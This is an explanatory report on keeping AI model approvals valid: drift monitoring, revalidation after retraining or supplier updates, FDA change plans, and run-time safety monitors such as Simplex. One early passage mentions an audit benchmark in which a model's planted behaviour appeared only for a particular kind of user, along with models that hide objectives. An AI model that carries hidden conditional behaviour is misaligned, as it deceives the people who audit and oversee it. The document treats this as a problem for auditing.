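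The pilot accepts only claims of the form "the model reliably does this in that context", such as that it refuses to help with biological weapons, which a verifier can check on a set of examples. This excludes the claims the paper is most concerned about, such as that a model has no hidden objective. The paper says the strongest objection is that internal evidence could become another weak proxy that only looks more scientific. It replies that three methods that agree are harder to fool than one, and that governments should demand narrower claims if the pilot fails.

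Most agencies can start with the narrower claim. The benefits office needs to show that its model sends at least 95% of letters to the right team, which it can test on real letters whose correct destination it knows. It doesn't need to prove that the model has no hidden objectives before letting it sort letters. Seth and Sankarapu agree that behavioural evidence is often adequate for claims like this, including claims about limits on a model's bias and capabilities.

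The office still has to choose the claim carefully. One of the planted behaviours in *AuditBench* appeared only when the user was a researcher at Anthropic, so small groups of claimants need their own tests.

The narrower claim is enough only while the model's powers are limited. A model that can only choose which of twelve teams receives a letter can at worst delay it. If the office later lets the model change bank details and approve payments, one rare failure could cost a claimant a month's income, and a 95% score for sorting letters would not justify giving it those powers.

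## How an approval ages when the world changes

A model can get worse in service even if nobody changes it. The customs agency's model is frozen, so the weights that passed the review in January are still running in December, but the cargo, the scanners and the smugglers' methods may all have changed. Drift is a change over time in the inputs, or in how they relate to correct answers, that can make a model worse.

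### Three kinds of drift

Let *x* be the image of a container, and let *y* be 1 if the container holds contraband and 0 otherwise. *P*(*x*) describes how often each image arrives, *P*(*y*) describes how common contraband is, and *P*(*y* | *x*) is the chance that a container with a given image holds contraband.

In a covariate shift, *P*(*x*) changes while *P*(*y* | *x*) stays the same. For example, the port might win a contract for chilled fruit and receive more refrigerated containers, while any given image remains as likely as before to show contraband. In an earlier example, the model caught 99% of the contraband in refrigerated containers and 94.5% in dry ones. That model's overall catch rate would rise or fall with the share of containers that are refrigerated.

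In a label shift, *P*(*y*) changes while *P*(*x* | *y*), the appearance of containers with and without contraband, stays the same. Suppose a gang moves to another port, and the share of containers holding contraband falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The model still catches 96% of the containers with contraband, because they look the same as before. But if it also flags 4% of clean containers, officers now have to open about 84 flagged containers for each find, up from about 43.

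In concept drift, *P*(*y* | *x*) changes. If smugglers start dissolving drugs in cartons of fruit juice, and the scanner shows no difference, an image that used to indicate an innocent container will sometimes come from one holding contraband. The frozen model will still classify that image as it did before.

Real changes often combine all three. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, note that correcting for a shift requires an assumption about what has stayed the same.

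### Ten months below the requirement

Suppose smugglers find a new way to conceal contraband, which soon accounts for 20% of all the contraband at the port. The model catches only half of it but still catches 96% of the rest, so its overall catch rate is

0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 96% = 86.8%

If this begins two months after a yearly review, the model falls short of its 95% requirement for ten months before the next review. If a port handles 600,000 containers a year and one in 1,000 holds contraband, about 500 containers with contraband arrive in those ten months. The model would have missed 20 of them at its old catch rate and now misses 66.

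The ten-month figure also depends on the next review detecting the problem. A frozen model gives the same answers to the same images, so if the agency reruns last year's test, the model will score 96% again. New test images help only if they include the new method of concealment. If the agency collects them only from containers that the model flagged, the catch rate will appear to be 100%, because the test will leave out any contraband the model missed.

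### Comparing new inputs with old ones

Correct answers are scarce, so many monitors look at the inputs. A two-sample test checks whether two sets of measurements could plausibly have come from the same source. For the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the agency might reduce each image to one number, such as the cargo's average density. For every density *z*, it compares the share of last year's images below *z* with the share of this month's, and it takes the largest gap:

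*Z* = max over *z* of |*F*(old images below *z*) − *F*(new images below *z*)|

Suppose the largest gap is 15 percentage points. With 200 images in each sample, chance would produce a gap above 13.6 points only about 5% of the time, so the test flags it. With 100 images in each, that threshold rises to about 19 points, so the test doesn't flag the same gap.

Two collections of images can have the same average density and still look very different. Rabanser and colleagues compared several ways of condensing images before testing them, using handwritten digits and small photographs altered in various ways. Comparing a trained classifier's outputs for the old and new images worked best overall. They acknowledge that the inputs can change without changing these outputs, but think this very unlikely unless somebody is trying to make it happen, as somebody is at a port.

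Another approach is to train a second classifier to tell last year's images from this month's. If it does better than guessing on images it has not seen, something has changed. The images it most confidently identifies as new can help show what changed, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest looking up the correct answers for those first. The customs agency could open the 50 containers that look least like last year's, which is far less work than opening thousands at random, but this helps only if the new concealment method leaves a visible trace.

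Banks that score credit risk often use the population stability index (PSI). They sort cases into groups and compare each group's old share *p* with its new share *q*:

PSI = Σ (*qᵢ* − *pᵢ*) ln(*qᵢ* / *pᵢ*)

| Container type | Share last year | Share this month | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 80% | 70% | 0.013 |
| Refrigerated | 15% | 20% | 0.014 |
| Tank | 5% | 10% | 0.035 |

The total PSI is 0.06. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes the usual rule, under which a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change and one of 0.25 or more means a substantial change. *Metric Hub* (2026), a collection of data quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper threshold at 0.2. Under either rule, the port's traffic has not changed substantially, even though the share of tank containers has doubled.

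Fixed limits like these also don't adjust for sample size. If the agency divides its traffic into ten equal groups and compares two samples of 100 containers, the PSI will average nearly 0.2 even when nothing has changed. With 100,000 containers in each sample, that average would be about 0.0002, so a PSI of 0.05 would indicate a real change, though perhaps an unimportant one.

### Charts that add up small changes

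If a monitor runs a test every week with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. In experiments reported in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023), naive repeated testing caused many false alarms, while methods based on cumulative sums kept the overall rate close to the intended 5%.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small excesses from one day to the next. If *xₜ* is today's measurement, μ its normal average and *k* an allowance for ordinary variation, then

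*Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ₋₁* + *xₜ* − μ − *k*)

and the chart raises an alarm when *S* reaches a chosen limit. Suppose the port normally gets ten unusual images a day, the allowance is 2 and the limit is 8. Over six days it gets 11, 9, 14, 13, 15 and 14 unusual images. The sum goes 0, 0, 2, 3, 6, 8, and the chart raises an alarm on the sixth day. None of those days was remarkable, since a traditional chart that reacts to single extreme values would have waited for a day with about 20. A higher limit would cause fewer false alarms but take longer to react to a real change.

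Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control*, applied such charts to medical images. Most of the team worked at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. In a simulation with 100 chest X-rays a day, the share of images that did not belong rose from at most 1% to between 3% and 5%, and the method detected the change within two days. This is a useful check on whether a model is receiving the right kind of image. But a chest X-ray showing an unfamiliar disease is much harder to recognise as unusual than a scan of another part of the body, and contraband hidden in a new way is more like the unfamiliar disease.

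### Alarms without harm, and harm without alarms

An input alarm shows that something has changed, but the change may be harmless or even helpful. Suppose refrigerated containers go from 15% of the port's traffic to 40%, and contraband is equally common in both types. The PSI is 0.33, well above the limit for a substantial change. But if the model catches 99% of contraband in refrigerated containers and 94.5% in the others, as in the earlier example, its overall catch rate rises from 95.2% to 96.3%. An agency that responded to the alarm by suspending the model would lose the benefit of that improvement. After a few such alarms, staff may start to ignore them.

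The new concealment method has the opposite effect. Contraband is in one container out of 1,000, and the new method accounts for 20% of it, so the method affects one container in 5,000. Even if every one of those containers looked unusual, the share of unusual images might rise only from 1% to 1.02%, which would add about 0.000004 to the PSI.

If the new method makes the containers look like ordinary cargo, *P*(*x*) doesn't change. No monitor that uses only the images can then detect the problem, because the mix of images is the same as before.

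Newer methods are designed to measure harm more directly. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes watching for disagreement between models instead of changes in the inputs, which should avoid many of the alarms that harmless changes cause. Its mathematical guarantee depends on assumptions about how the data change. Any method that works without correct answers needs such assumptions, because some harmful changes leave the inputs unchanged.

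*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes reproducing the observed change in older data whose correct answers are known. For the refrigerated containers, the agency could draw a sample of its old test images in which 40% show refrigerated containers, and score the model on that sample. The method also tries to separate changes in the population from faults in the data supply, since both can cause the same alarm. In experiments on real data with simulated faults, this separation generally improved the estimates. The approach would not help with the new concealment method, because none of the old images show it.

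*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a third approach, in which a second model predicts the answers for the many unlabeled cases and these predictions are combined with a small number of true answers. The method limits the chance of a false alarm without assumptions about the data, and it works best when the second model predicts well. If the second model also misses the new concealment method, the agency must still rely on the few true answers to detect the problem.

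### Waiting for correct answers

The direct way to detect a fall in the catch rate is to count misses among containers known to hold contraband. Suppose the agency wants an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 96% to 86.8% and will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. With *p*₀ as the old miss rate (0.04) and *p*₁ as the new one (0.132), a common approximation for the number of cases is

*n* = [(1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

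This approximation gives 44 cases, which is somewhat too low because there are so few misses. An exact calculation gives 50 cases, with an alarm if the model misses five or more. To show that the catch rate is below the required 95%, and not merely lower than before, the agency needs 76 cases.

The fifty cases must be a fair sample of all the contraband, including contraband in containers that the model didn't flag, which officers rarely open. If one container in 1,000 holds contraband, the agency would have to open about 50,000 containers at random to find 50 cases. That is a month's traffic at this port. A team that opened 100 containers a day would need 500 days, which is longer than the interval between reviews.

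Opening some kinds of container more often than others complicates the count but doesn't rule it out. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) deals with a similar problem in hospitals, where doctors act on a model's prediction and so affect which outcomes are observed. One of its solutions is to give more weight to cases that were less likely to be observed. If officers open one in 100 unflagged containers at random, each miss they find counts as 100.

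This removes the bias towards flagged containers, but it doesn't solve the shortage of cases. Opening one in 100 unflagged containers at this port means nearly 6,000 openings a year, which would turn up less than one miss a year on average, even with the new concealment method in use.

Other agencies learn the correct answers much sooner. When the benefits office's language model sends a letter to the wrong team, that team will probably notice within days and send it on. If the office handles 1,000 letters a day and records each correction, it can detect a fall in accuracy from 96% to 86.8% in less than a week.

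### How quickly models have decayed

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) provided early evidence that models decay. They trained four common types of model on each of 32 data sets, covering weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. They chose data without abrupt changes, trained each model on one year of it, and tested the model at various later dates. Of the 128 combinations of model and data set, 91% got worse with age.

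The 91% comes from models that predicted numbers such as tomorrow's temperature or share price, so it is weak evidence about a model that looks for contraband or cancer. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a guide to introducing AI in pathology departments, warns against reading the figure as an estimate of how many pathology tools will degrade.

Vela and colleagues also found that, on one set of weather data, a neural network worked well for a year and then abruptly got worse, while a simpler model trained on the same data stayed accurate for several years. In some models, the typical error stayed low while the worst errors grew. An official therefore can't assume that a year of good results will continue, or that one model's record applies to another.

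Vela and colleagues conclude that data drift can't fully explain this ageing and that the causes lie in the models. This can't be entirely right for frozen models, because their average error would not have changed if *P*(*x*) and *P*(*y* | *x*) had both stayed the same. It is more likely that the data changed in ways that were hard to see, and that some models were more sensitive to those changes than others.

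Later studies have found very different rates of decay. In *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026), the AUC of a classifier that predicted engagement with questions on an online forum dropped from about 0.76 to below 0.45 in a year, which is worse than guessing. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) tested models that predict suicide risk. The AUC of eight-year-old models was more than 17% lower than that of newly trained models with two of the training methods, but about 8% lower with a method designed to withstand drift.

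A model can also keep its AUC and become less useful. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on emergency patients at an Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017 to predict which patients the hospital would admit. They then ran the frozen model on 455,496 later visits, up to the end of 2023. The PSI for patients' main complaint was above 0.25 in every quarter but one, yet the average AUC was 0.875, slightly higher than the 0.860 on the original data.

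However, the hospital would have used the model to forecast how many beds it needed, and those forecasts were wrong by 7.4 beds a day on average, compared with almost nothing on the original data. The AUC depends only on whether the model ranks patients correctly. If 100 patients each have a predicted risk of 30%, the hospital prepares 30 beds. If their true risk has risen to 37%, it is seven beds short, even though the ranking hasn't changed. Retraining reduced the average error to between 4.0 and 4.5 beds, and retraining quarterly was no better than retraining every six months.

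In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during that time. The table compares the systems' results before deployment with those from the seventh month onward. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the model's high risk estimates are too high and its low ones too low.

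| System | AUC | Calibration slope | Usual wait for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients about to need intensive care | 0.82 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.71 | 1 to 3 days |
| Sepsis | 0.80 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.69 | 3 to 14 days |
| Help with diagnosis | 0.84 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.85 | 2 to 8 weeks |
| Risk estimated from scans | 0.86 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.89 | 7 to 30 days |

In the first six months, the intensive-care model's AUC fell by only 0.01, but its calibration slope dropped to 0.88. Staff who monitored only the AUC would have noticed the decline later.

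The decline in calibration was more closely associated with missing and late inputs, such as laboratory results that had not arrived when the model ran, than with changes in the patients' demographics, which mattered little. The study covers only four systems and can't prove that missing data caused the decline. Still, missing and late inputs are easy to monitor because doing so doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The customs agency could count incomplete scans and missing cargo documents every day.

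### Obstacles to monitoring

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops on monitoring in 2025, with more than 250 participants, and reviewed 87 papers. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published the results in March 2026. They concentrate on systems that generate text or images, but several of the obstacles apply to the customs model as well:

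- Correct answers are often late, expensive or unavailable.
- Agencies may have no agreed baseline, or no agreed size of change that should lead to action.
- Some declines show only after long tracking, which requires extra record-keeping.
- Logs may be scattered across several systems, and privacy or security rules may restrict who can read them.
- Monitoring costs money, and many organisations lack qualified staff or a strong incentive to look for problems.

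A missing baseline is the easiest of these problems to fix, because the agency can record one at approval. If it records the distribution of input images, the model's usual share of flagged containers and its test results by cargo type, staff can compare later data with them. The agency should also decide who will act on an alarm. One workshop participant complained that the plan was unclear when a monitor found an anomaly.

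Rao and colleagues document these problems without prescribing solutions. They leave open how often agencies should monitor a system; one participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" They also leave open whether agencies should re-evaluate a system on a schedule or after particular events.

### Fixed dates and triggers

With a fixed schedule, the delay depends on when the change happens. If changes are equally likely at any time, a yearly review finds them after six months on average and a quarterly review after six weeks. In the customs example, a quarterly review would have come one month after the new concealment method appeared and could have limited the extra misses to about five, instead of 46.

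But each of those reviews would need its own 50,000 random openings, and four reviews a year would mean opening a third of all the containers. Without new evidence, the agency would only be repeating an old test more often. If the agency always tests images from January, it could also miss a problem that returns every August. Vela and colleagues found that some models' errors rose and fell in a yearly cycle, even when the data showed no obvious seasons.

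Reviews triggered by monitoring avoid both problems when correct answers arrive quickly. The benefits office could plot misdirected letters on a CUSUM chart and hold a review whenever the chart crosses its alarm threshold. This would find most problems sooner than quarterly reviews and avoid reviews when nothing had changed. The office would still need an occasional scheduled check of letters that nobody sent back, in case some teams had stopped reporting mistakes.

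For the customs agency, the most useful triggers for a review may come from outside the model. Police might find drugs inland in a container that had passed through the port unflagged, or another port might report a new hiding place. One such case is almost no evidence about the catch rate, but three with the same kind of concealment are a good reason to test the model on that method. The agency could hide imitation contraband the same way in 50 containers and scan them. This would measure how well the model detects the method, but not how common the method is, and it wouldn't require opening containers at random. A new scanner or trade route should also trigger a review.

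NIST's security framework lets an agency with good enough monitoring replace an approval's expiry date with ongoing authorisation. That may suit the benefits office's letter sorting, but it would be a mistake for the customs model, whose monitors can fail to raise an alert while the model misses half of a new kind of contraband. The official should keep the expiry date and treat triggers as reasons to hold a review early.

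The approval should also specify what happens after an alarm. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting warning and stop thresholds in advance, which lead to an investigation or, if safety is at risk, a temporary suspension. It advises finding the cause before deciding whether to retrain the model. If a scanner's detector is wearing out, the agency should replace it, because a model retrained on the faulty images might do worse once the scanner is fixed.

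## What happens to an approval when the model changes

If the customs model starts missing a new kind of contraband, the agency will probably want to retrain it. But the official approved one particular set of weights, and retraining produces another. The agency has to work out how much of the evidence behind the approval still applies to the new model.

The British safety consultancy Adelard expects that any change to a model's training data, algorithm or training process will probably require complete revalidation. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (March 2026), its study for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, points out that test results apply only to the version tested. Engineers can't limit retesting to the parts that a change affects, because even the order of the training data can change the result, and new errors may be unrelated to the purpose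 of the change.

The agency would still not have to start from nothing, because some of its evidence doesn't depend on the weights:

| Change | Evidence that can survive | Evidence to collect again |
|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains the model | Requirements, domain description, labels on old images, test plan | Test scores, proofs, checks for reliance on cues such as lane numbers, comparison of the trained and installed programs |
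| The model learns in service | Requirements, limits that separate software places on the outputs | All evidence about behaviour, each time the weights change |
| A supplier updates the model | The agency's own requirements and test cases | Test scores, and whatever the supplier reported about the old version's training |
| A supplier retires a version | The same, plus records of past outputs | All evidence about the replacement's behaviour |

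The agency should also check the evidence in the middle column. If it retrained the model because smugglers had changed their methods, the old test images no longer represent the cargo.

### A higher score with new mistakes

Suppose the benefits office tests its letter-sorting model on 100 letters, and the model sends 90 to the right team. A new version gets 92 right. Comparing the two versions letter by letter gives this table:

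| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Old version wrong | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

The new version fixes seven mistakes and makes five new ones. The averages show only the net reduction of two, which would be the same if the new version had fixed two mistakes and made no new ones, or fixed ten and made eight.

The five new mistakes may all involve the same kind of letter. Suppose six of the 100 letters report a death in the family, and the old version sorted all six correctly. If the five new mistakes are all among these six, accuracy on them has dropped from 100% to 17% even though overall accuracy has risen. Staff may be slow to notice, because after a year with the old version they know which letters it tends to misdirect and have no reason to check the kinds it always got right.

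The table is also only weak evidence of improvement. Twelve results changed. If the new version were no better overall, each change would be equally likely to be a fix or a new mistake, and there would be a 39% chance that at least seven of the 12 were fixes. If the test had instead used 1,000 letters and found 70 fixes and 50 new mistakes, the chance of at least that many fixes would be about 4%.

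Officials can add a requirement that covers such differences. For example, the office could require that a new version misdirect fewer than 1% of the letters that the old version sorted correctly. Under the zero-failure rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take 299 such letters without a new mistake. The version in the table would fail this requirement, which may be too strict if the mistakes are easy to correct, so the office could set a strict limit for urgent letters and a looser one for the rest. Language models can also give different answers to the same letter, so the office should first run the old version twice on the same letters and count how many answers change.

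Comparing two versions of a model can take much less work than measuring the accuracy of one. The office can run both versions on the same incoming letters, and staff need to read only the letters on which they disagree, because where the versions agree, they are both right or both wrong.

The customs agency can do something similar. Suppose it runs both models for a month and opens every container that only one of them flags. If officers find contraband in two containers that only the old model flagged and in five that only the new one flagged, the new model has caught three more. The agency doesn't need random openings to make this comparison, because contraband that both models miss doesn't change the difference between them, but the comparison doesn't give either model's catch rate.

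### When a supplier changes the model

An agency knows when it has retrained its own model, but a supplier can replace a language model without changing the name that customers use. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 on the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 improved greatly at this task. On questions that required combining several facts, GPT-4 improved and GPT-3.5 got worse.

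Critics objected that the prime-number test measured changed behaviour, not lost ability. If half the numbers in a test are prime, a model that calls every number composite will score 50%, however good it is at arithmetic. This is a good objection to the claim that GPT-4 had become less capable, but it matters less to an agency that approved a model on the basis of its behaviour. Chen, Zaharia and Zou also found that both models made more formatting mistakes in computer code in June. Suppose the benefits office's software expects the one-word answer "records", and an updated model replies with a polite sentence instead. The software may fail to route the letter, even though the model chose the right team.

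*ChatLog* (2023) describes repeated tests of ChatGPT that year. ChatGPT's score on a reading test fell from 58% in March to 48% in April. On a test of recognising emotions, its score rose from 25% in June to 29% in July and was back at 25% in September. Results changed notably from March to April and from June to July but little from April to May, which suggests that OpenAI updated the model at particular times.

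An agency can look for sudden changes in a model's answers by sending it the same letters every day and comparing its answers with saved ones. The agency doesn't need to know the correct answers to do this. If an update changes 12% of answers, a set of 25 letters has about a 96% chance of including at least one changed answer, provided the model otherwise answers consistently.

Many suppliers let customers request a fixed version by name, which prevents most unexpected changes until the supplier retires that version. After that, the evidence about the version is still true, but nobody can run it on new letters or use it to reproduce a decision that a claimant has appealed. Before the retirement date, the office should save the old version's answers to its test letters, along with the full input and output for real cases.

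The contract should also give the office enough notice. If the office needs two months to collect fresh letters, one to compare the versions and one for the official's review, three months' notice is too short. The office would have to use a model that nobody had finished reviewing, or sort letters by hand until the review was over.

Keeping an old version for as long as possible has risks too, because the new one may be better, as it was with Epic's sepsis model.

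### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. Congress gave it this power in December 2022, and the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how to use it for devices with AI. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change plan with the device, and the FDA reviews them together. The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar, stresses that these plans are optional.

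One of the FDA's examples is software that monitors patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. Its plan would have three parts:

1. The description of changes lists a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Here, retraining must reduce false alarms without lowering the share of unstable patients detected by more than a stated margin. The description also covers how often updates will happen, whether people or software will install them, and whether all hospitals will get the same version.
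2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect new data, keep test data separate, retrain the model and test it. It sets the pass marks in advance and covers how to install the update, inform users and monitor the results. If the new version fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must record this and not release the change.
3. The impact assessment compares the device with and without each change, including the risk of bias. It explains how the tests control the risks, how one change might affect another, and what all the changes would do together.

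Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release new versions that follow it without another submission. It must document each change and update the labelling where necessary. If it departs from the plan, it will probably need a new submission, and selling the changed device without one is generally illegal.

The FDA wants manufacturers to compare each new version with the original device as well as with the latest version. Comparing only with the latest version would let small losses add up. If each version may detect up to 2 percentage points fewer cases than the one before, five updates could lower detection by 10 points. Requiring every version to stay within 2 points of the original limits the total loss to 2 points, apart from measurement error.

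The plan doesn't cover every improvement that retraining might produce, as these examples from the FDA show:

| Device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Fewer false alarms, with detection inside the stated margin | A claim that it can predict instability before it begins |
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Use with two more smartphones whose cameras meet the stated specifications | Use with a thermal camera, or directly by patients |
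| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, if the manufacturer judges the results against a different reference standard |

A plan can't cover a change to a device's intended use. The FDA also considers a plan unsuitable for most changes to the patients or conditions a device is meant for, because it would struggle to judge the safety of those changes in advance. Changing the plan generally requires a new submission.

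The pass marks in the patient monitor example are averages, so a new version could pass while getting some patients wrong whom the old one got right. The FDA suggests, but does not require, that manufacturers consider two questions that would help with this. The first is how they will notice changes in performance for subgroups of patients. The second is whether they will rerun the new model on earlier patients' data and tell people about clinically important differences.

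Manufacturers may also repeat a failed test if they find that the failure was unrelated to the plan. This is sensible if a file was corrupted, but each repeat on the same data gives a bad model another chance to pass by luck.

By December 2024, the FDA had reviewed submissions with predetermined change control plans, mostly for machine-learning devices. It reissued its guidance in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which recommends the same three parts. The submissions and the reissued guidance show that manufacturers and the FDA take the plans seriously, but they are weak evidence that the plans work. The examples in the 2024 edition are all hypothetical, so they can't show whether devices updated under a plan have stayed safe and effective.

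### Substantial modification and continuous authorisation

The EU AI Act (2024) similarly requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to show that it meets the legal requirements before putting it on the market, and again after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in service, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented don't count as substantial.

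Whether an unplanned change is substantial depends partly on its effects, so a provider that retrains a model may have to test the new version to find out whether it needs a new assessment. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, including an agency that bought it, takes on the provider's duties. A benefits office that retrained a supplier's eligibility model on its own cases could therefore become responsible for the new assessment.

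In the US Defense Department, some teams can release new software without separate security approval for each version. Under this practice, called continuous authorisation to operate, an official approves the way a team builds and runs its software. A 2022 department memo requires the team to monitor its security safeguards continuously, defend actively against attacks, and use an approved development process with a secure supply chain.

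This makes more sense for security than for accuracy. Automated tools can check each release for known weaknesses, and frequent releases let a team fix new ones quickly. But a good development process can still produce a bad model, so the team needs separate evidence that each new model is accurate.

Defence ministries have strong reasons to want faster approvals. According to *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), forces buy equipment over decades but must change its software and AI models within days or hours. The paper calls for incremental certification, which would let officials build on earlier approvals as a system changes, but its timetable puts the demonstration of this in 2027–2029.

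### Models that learn in service

Adelard argues that officials would need evidence that every possible change in behaviour is safe before they could approve a model that learns in service. It judges that providing this evidence is "likely to be infeasible in most cases", and would limit such models to uses where any future behaviour is tolerable. A tool that searches a plant's records for patterns might qualify if it can't affect any safety function, though operators may still act on its output.

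This is an expert judgement rather than an experimental result, and it reflects the high standards of nuclear safety. The FDA is more open to the idea and will consider plans in which software installs changes automatically. It suggests that manufacturers set limits on those changes.

The two positions are closer than they seem. If software trains a new version overnight and installs it only after it passes a fixed test, the device runs a series of frozen models, each with its own test result. Adelard's objection is much stronger for a model whose weights change after every case, because nobody has tested the version that will handle the next case.

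Frequent automatic tests still give bad versions many chances to pass. In the earlier example, a model with a 5% miss rate had a 4.8% chance of passing a test on 59 contraband images. If the software produced such a model every week and tested it on new images each time, the chance that at least one would pass within a year would be about 92%. The tests would also use more than 3,000 contraband images a year, but only about 600 containers with contraband pass through the port annually.

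### Assurance cases that update themselves

Adelard warns that a safety argument may take much more work to keep up to date for an AI system than for conventional software. Some researchers hope to automate part of this work. Because an assurance case links each claim to its evidence, software could in principle find the claims that a change affects. After the customs agency retrained its model, the software would reopen the claims about the catch rate and the installed program, and could leave the claim about the labels on the old images unchanged.

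Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, built part of such a system. Their example is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. A controller slows the robot above one radiation level and stops it above a higher one. Engineers list properties to check, such as whether the robot always stops when radiation is critical and how likely it is to complete its patrol. A program called PRISM works out the answers from a mathematical description of the robot. Whenever an engineer saves the list, the researchers' tool reruns PRISM and rewrites the assurance case, with one claim for each property and the latest result as its evidence.

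This avoids copying mistakes, but it has been demonstrated only for the design stage of an illustrative robot. The researchers still manually link the results of a second checking program and add the labels that later updates would need. They haven't yet built the monitors that would reopen a claim when the robot's behaviour in service contradicts an assumption, and they leave learned components to future work. An updated assurance case could still be wrong about a real robot if the mathematical description doesn't match the robot.

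*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to include learned components. Developers would write down the conditions each component assumes and the properties its outputs should have. They would keep versions of these documents, updated as the model, its training data and its operational domain change. This would help a reviewer see which assumptions belong to which model, but the proposal is part of a research agenda, and the paper lists certification over a system's whole life among the unsolved problems.

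The benefits office could already use software to rerun the tests after each update and put the new accuracy figure into the assurance case. If the software did this for the version that scored 92%, the claim would look stronger, but its readers would not learn about the five letters on bereavement. The software should also list every letter that the new version gets wrong and the old one got right, and keep the claim open until an official has read the list.

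## Limiting an unproven model at run time

The misdirected letters about bereavement would have done less harm if the benefits office had also used a simple rule that sends every letter mentioning a death certificate to the bereavement team, whatever the model recommends. Any caseworker can read such a rule, and it keeps working when the model's weights change. The rule is a run-time monitor, a component simpler than the model that checks it during operation and can override it. Engineers use the same approach, called run-time assurance, for models whose failures could kill people. They can't prove that the model is right, so they try to prove that the parts around it will keep it within safe limits.

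### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design is Simplex, which Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, credit to a 2001 paper by Sha. Engineers first wanted it for trying out complex new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It combines a high-performance controller that nobody can guarantee, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge. With a learned model as the high-performance controller, each cycle goes like this:

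1. The model proposes an action.
2. The monitor works out whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe afterwards.
3. If it could, the action goes ahead. If not, the simple controller takes over.

As Zheng and colleagues explain, the simple controller, or fallback, only has to keep the system safe or bring it back to safety, not do the model's job, so engineers have much less to verify. It could even be a small network with its own proof. But the monitor must switch while the fallback can still work, and engineers have to design the switching rule separately for each system.

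### A taxiing aircraft

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration at Collins Aerospace. A network uses camera images to estimate how far an aircraft is from the centre line, and this estimate guides the steering. Three conventional programs estimate the same distance, one from GPS, one from the painted line in the image and one from inertial sensors. The system uses whichever of these three estimates is currently most reliable and commands the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt.

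In an invented example, the aircraft must stay within 5 metres of the centre line. It is 2 metres off, is drifting outwards at 0.3 metres per second, and needs 6 seconds to stop. The position estimate may be wrong by 1 metre. In the worst case the aircraft would stop 2 + (0.3 × 6) + 1 = 4.8 metres from the line, so the network may continue. One second later the sum is 5.1 metres, and the monitor brakes. If the aircraft were moving at half the speed at that point, the drift and the stopping time would both halve, and the sum would be 3.75 metres. Slowing down early therefore avoids some unnecessary stops and gives the network time to recover.

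The calculation depends on the monitor's own accuracy. Without GPS or a visible line, the system must rely on the inertial sensors, whose errors build up over time. Once the possible error exceeds 5 metres, the monitor has to stop the aircraft, even though it may be exactly on the line.

To test the design, the team deliberately used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and then used to steer the aircraft at four in the afternoon, and the monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. The team also generated, from a formal specification, the components that choose the estimate and the speed, with a proof that they follow the specification. The proof covers the switching logic and would not reveal a faulty GPS receiver.

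NASA has flown a system based on the same principle in tests with small drones. Its safety functions ran independently of the unassured autopilot and could start an emergency manoeuvre automatically or through the pilot (Ancel, 2024).

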